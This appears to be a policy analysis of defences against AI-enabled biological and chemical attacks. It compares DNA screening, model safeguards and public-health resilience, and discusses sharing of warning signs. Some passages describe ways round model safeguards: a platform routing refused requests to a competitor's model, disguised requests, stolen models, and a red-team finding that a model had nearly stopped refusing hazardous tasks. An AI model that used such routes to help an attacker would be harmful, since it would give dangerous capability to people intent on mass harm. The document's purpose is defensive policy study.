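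RAND sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a "near-peer" state, whose AI and life sciences research is close to the United States' own. Attackers with few resources are easier to block because they depend on other people for information and materials. States have their own scientists, laboratories and suppliers, so access controls mostly cannot stop them. But states have more to lose from retaliation, so they are easier to deter.

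Groups driven by ideology are often easy to disrupt but hard to deter. A group that is both wealthy and ideological may be the most difficult case, because it could use money to get around some controls and the threat of punishment might not deter it.

The record of attempted biological attacks is somewhat reassuring. The US security think tank CNAS (2024) wrote that states were unlikely to mount large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups had tried more often, but with limited success because the work is so difficult. So the people most willing to attack have mostly been those whom controls can best obstruct. The models of 2025 and 2026, which came after CNAS wrote this, might remove some of that difficulty.

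RAND found that several of its measures would be weaker if the United States acted alone. Guerra argues that access controls and early warning will fail if they cover only half the world, and wants coordination with China in particular. The hardest measures would also take more than four years to build, longer than a presidential term. They would need steady funding throughout, which makes them particularly vulnerable to a drop in political interest. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a "boom-and-bust cycle" of White House interest in biosecurity that has lasted nearly 30 years and six administrations.

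ScholarPeer calls the strategy a design brief rather than a forecast. Nobody can yet apply the arithmetic above to all nine measures, because most lack reliable figures for how often they would fail, alone or together. Deciding how much to spend on each kind of defence requires those figures, although RAND's advice to use several kinds does not depend on them.

### What each side can tell the other

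Model tests can give the people who run supply controls early warning that a barrier is weakening, but at present nobody has a duty to act on that warning. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026), a RAND report, finds no existing mechanism that ties safeguards to specific advances in AI. It proposes an "if-then" framework for biological design tools, in which governments agree in advance how they will respond if a tool gains a certain ability.

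Developers' own capability thresholds work in a similar way, but they trigger changes only to the developer's model. The same results could also prompt action elsewhere:

| What a test shows | Barrier that may be weakening | Who outside the company needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Novices do better at practical laboratory work | Tacit knowledge | DNA suppliers and contract laboratories |
| Models can build or operate biological design tools | Lists of known dangerous sequences | The bodies that set screening standards |
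| Non-experts write better radiological plans | Technical knowledge | Regulators that license radioactive sources |
| Models can replace scarce specialists | The shortage of experts | Intelligence agencies and public health planners |

The second row is already urgent, since GPT-6.2 Astra can rebuild published design tools. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that attempts to expand the lists could quickly fall behind, although it thought the best AI systems were still far from being able to design novel organisms easily. It recommends more money for NIST, which will test the screening systems. If developers privately gave NIST relevant results before each release, NIST could decide what to check next without waiting for a failure.

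Information from suppliers would also help developers, who need to know how well screening works in practice to judge how much a high test score matters. Patterns in suspicious orders could show which kinds of attacker testers should imitate. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes technical safeguards on models from "societal safeguards", such as supply chain security. It says AI developers can help with societal safeguards by sharing information, reporting problems and supporting defensive research.

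*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) suggests a more direct connection, with someone checking metadata or audit logs before a company makes the DNA. A log could show how a customer arrived at a design, which the sequence alone would not. This would work best for tools that run on the provider's computers. People who run a tool on their own machines could alter the log or fail to keep one, and refusing every order without a log would block a lot of harmless research.

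### Sharing warning signs

RAND also argues that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies could find attackers by combining warning signs that each would dismiss as noise. The platform that Anthropic discovered in 2026 used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so neither company alone could see all of the platform's work.

A simple example shows how much combining signs could help. Suppose that ten out of a million people are attackers. Three organisations each look for a different warning sign, and each sign appears for half the attackers and 1% of everyone else. If the signs are independent, the average results are:

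| Signs required before anyone investigates | Attackers found | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation's sign | 5 | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| The signs of two organisations | 2.5 | 100 | 2.4% |
| The signs of all three | 1.25 | 1 | 56% |

No agency could investigate 10,000 people thoroughly, but it could look at the 100 who show two signs. However, requiring two signs misses three quarters of the attackers, so an organisation that sees one very alarming sign should still report it immediately.

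Real results would probably be worse than these, because harmless activities that look suspicious also tend to occur together. A virologist who studies bird flu may ask a model about it, order parts of its genetic code and hire a contract laboratory, all for the same legitimate project. Several warning signs together are a good reason to ask questions, but they don't prove bad intent.

Privacy is the most obvious obstacle to sharing. Conversations with a model may include medical details, trade secrets or unpublished research, and a shared list of suspicious scientists could damage careers if it leaked. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Paris workshop that considered ways for the AI and biosecurity communities to share information while protecting privacy. Each company could send coded identifiers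 to a trusted body, which would learn a person's name only if several companies had flagged the same code. This would miss attackers who used a different identity with each company or reached a model through a reseller.

The law can also discourage companies from sharing information. A company that wrongly reports a customer may face a lawsuit, and one that records a warning but fails to act on it may look worse in court than one that never checked. US federal law protects banks from civil liability when they report suspicious payments to the authorities. A similar protection for AI companies and DNA suppliers would make reporting less risky, though it could also encourage them to report too much. Reporting duties are also uneven. DNA suppliers that take part in the new US policy must report suspicious orders, while AI developers in California and the EU must report only serious incidents.

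Secrecy is harder to solve by changing the law. A developer may not want to reveal which dangerous steps its model does well, and a government may be unable to explain why an order worries it. NNSA and Anthropic developed the nuclear classifier without exchanging secrets or users' conversations, which suggests a partial solution. A similar effort in biology would need many more participants, and each would make a leak more likely.

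### The case for physical barriers first

Those who would put physical barriers first point out that an attacker eventually has to make something, which requires obtaining materials. Information controls can fail in many ways because knowledge is easy to copy. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) reports that the Stanford team that designed new viruses with AI in 2026 still had to do a great deal of manual laboratory work. The team's viruses infect bacteria, not people.

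Physical controls also work when AI is not involved. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, breaks deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents into planning and physical stages, and looks for places in each where policymakers could intervene. If AI turns out to add little to the danger, the money spent on screening will still have bought protection against older threats.

This position is strongest for open-weight models, because a DNA supplier's checks don't depend on a model's safeguards. The burden on science is also fairly small if most legitimate orders pass quickly. But physical barriers do little against a state or a trusted insider, and Guerra notes that some attackers would not need a commercial supplier. Such barriers are also less useful against chemical weapons, because industry needs so many of the ingredients. The new US policy does not take full effect until October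 2027.

### The case for model safeguards first

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the main argument for acting on models first. Few people have had both the desire to commit mass murder and the skill to do it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes him as warning that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". If he is right, a safeguard on the model stops such people from gaining the skill they lacked, before anyone has obtained materials. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) similarly says that AI shortens work that once required years of specialised expertise and costly laboratories.

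Developers can also act quickly. After SecureBio reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had almost stopped refusing certain hazardous tasks, OpenAI supplied updated versions within a week, faster than any government could write a screening rule. Because a small number of companies make the most capable models, a few decisions can affect hundreds of millions of users. The Belfer Center proposes that the US government authorise private auditors to enforce biological safeguards on these models, so that protection would not depend on each company's goodwill.

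Transformer points out that the evidence for Amodei's argument is still limited, and the trial at Active Site found no clear gain for novices using mid-2025 models. Model safeguards also do the most harm to science of the three approaches when they are too broad. Anthropic's first classifier for Claude Fable 5 made the model almost useless for biology, and no DNA supplier could affect a whole field that way by checking orders. The greatest weakness of model safeguards is that they don't work on open-weight models. They can still delay misuse while the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, but the delay is useful only if somebody builds other defences in that time.

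Safeguards are also unlikely to stop a state weapons programme, though they could slow it down. A government may be able to steal a model, train its own or disguise its scientists as ordinary researchers.

### The case for resilience first

Resilience means being able to detect an outbreak early, limit its spread and treat the people who fall ill. Its supporters argue that every attempt to prevent an attack may eventually fail, and that a country needs these abilities for natural epidemics anyway. They also help with laboratory accidents. Since resilience doesn't depend on how the attacker got the pathogen, it works equally well whether or not AI played any part.

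It may also prevent attacks. Guerra describes "deterrence by denial", in which attackers give up because they expect to achieve little. Early detection, combined with methods for tracing an engineered pathogen to its source, would also make attackers fear being identified. She argues that denial works only if governments show what they can do by responding quickly to real outbreaks anywhere in the world. DTRA, the US defence agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, describes a similar "denial defense" that would coordinate the whole government. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) builds a national strategy around the idea.

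Resilience is the most promising approach against states, which supply controls can rarely block. It also places few restrictions on researchers, and may benefit science by paying for disease surveillance and new medicines. But someone who wants to cause fear, or who expects to die in the attack, may not care that doctors will eventually contain it. Resilience also works only after people have been exposed. The Belfer Center notes that public health systems often identify a threat only once it is spreading, though wastewater monitoring, air sampling and genetic sequencing could shorten the delay. A chemical attack could be over before any of these methods helped.

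The largest problem is time. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI could improve attackers' abilities much faster than anyone can build physical defences. Software can reach millions of people in a day, while buildings, equipment and trained staff take far longer to put in place. They may be too pessimistic about defenders, who can use AI to develop vaccines and analyse surveillance data, but vaccines must still be tested in trials and manufactured.

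### Choosing between them

The table compares the three positions on the points that divide their supporters most.

| | Physical barriers | Model safeguards | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers most affected | Novices and small groups | Novices and small groups; sometimes experts | All, including states |
| Cost to science | Low to moderate | Low if precise, high if broad | Low, with some benefits |
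| Open-weight models | Still works | Mostly fails | Still works |
| Time to build | Months to years | Days to months | Years |

Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "first". Supporters may mean the defence that would reduce the risk most for the next dollar, or the one governments should start building soonest, and these may be different defences.

Decisions about where to spend more money on defences can start from a simple calculation. If the defences work independently, expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that gets past each defence and by the damage from a success, so halving any one of these halves the expected harm. Cutting the share of dangerous orders that a screening system misses from 40% to 20% therefore reduces expected harm by as much as cutting the share of requests that a classifier misses from 2% to 1%. The first improvement will often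 be cheaper, because a weak defence tends to have obvious faults.

By this rule, there is a strong case for spending the next dollar in biology on DNA screening. In the covert test that Zakaria and colleagues describe, most suppliers filled orders they should have questioned, while the classifiers on GPT-6.2 Astra blocked every request in SecureBio's hazardous-task test. The two results are not directly comparable, because SecureBio's test used direct requests and a determined attacker would try to disguise them. But the gap is large, and screening would also cover people who use open-weight models. In chemistry, the same rule would probably favour model safeguards.

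The case for starting early is strongest for resilience, because it takes the longest to build. If open-weight models follow the best closed ones by six months to a year, governments have about that long between a worrying result on a closed model and the release of a similar model that anyone can download. A defence that takes four years to build, if started only after that result, would be ready at least three years too late. Governments therefore need to begin before a test proves the danger, though they can use later results to decide how quickly to expand.

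*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* supports a mixture of measures. Its seven preferred strategies include bug bounties and filters for biological design tools, stronger enforcement of existing rules on materials and equipment, and better surveillance and tracing of outbreaks. The Belfer Center accepts that regulation often has compliance costs and wants governments to keep checking its effects on innovation. These costs and effects matter for every measure here, because researchers who find a safeguard unworkable will look for ways around it, and attackers may be able to use the same workarounds.
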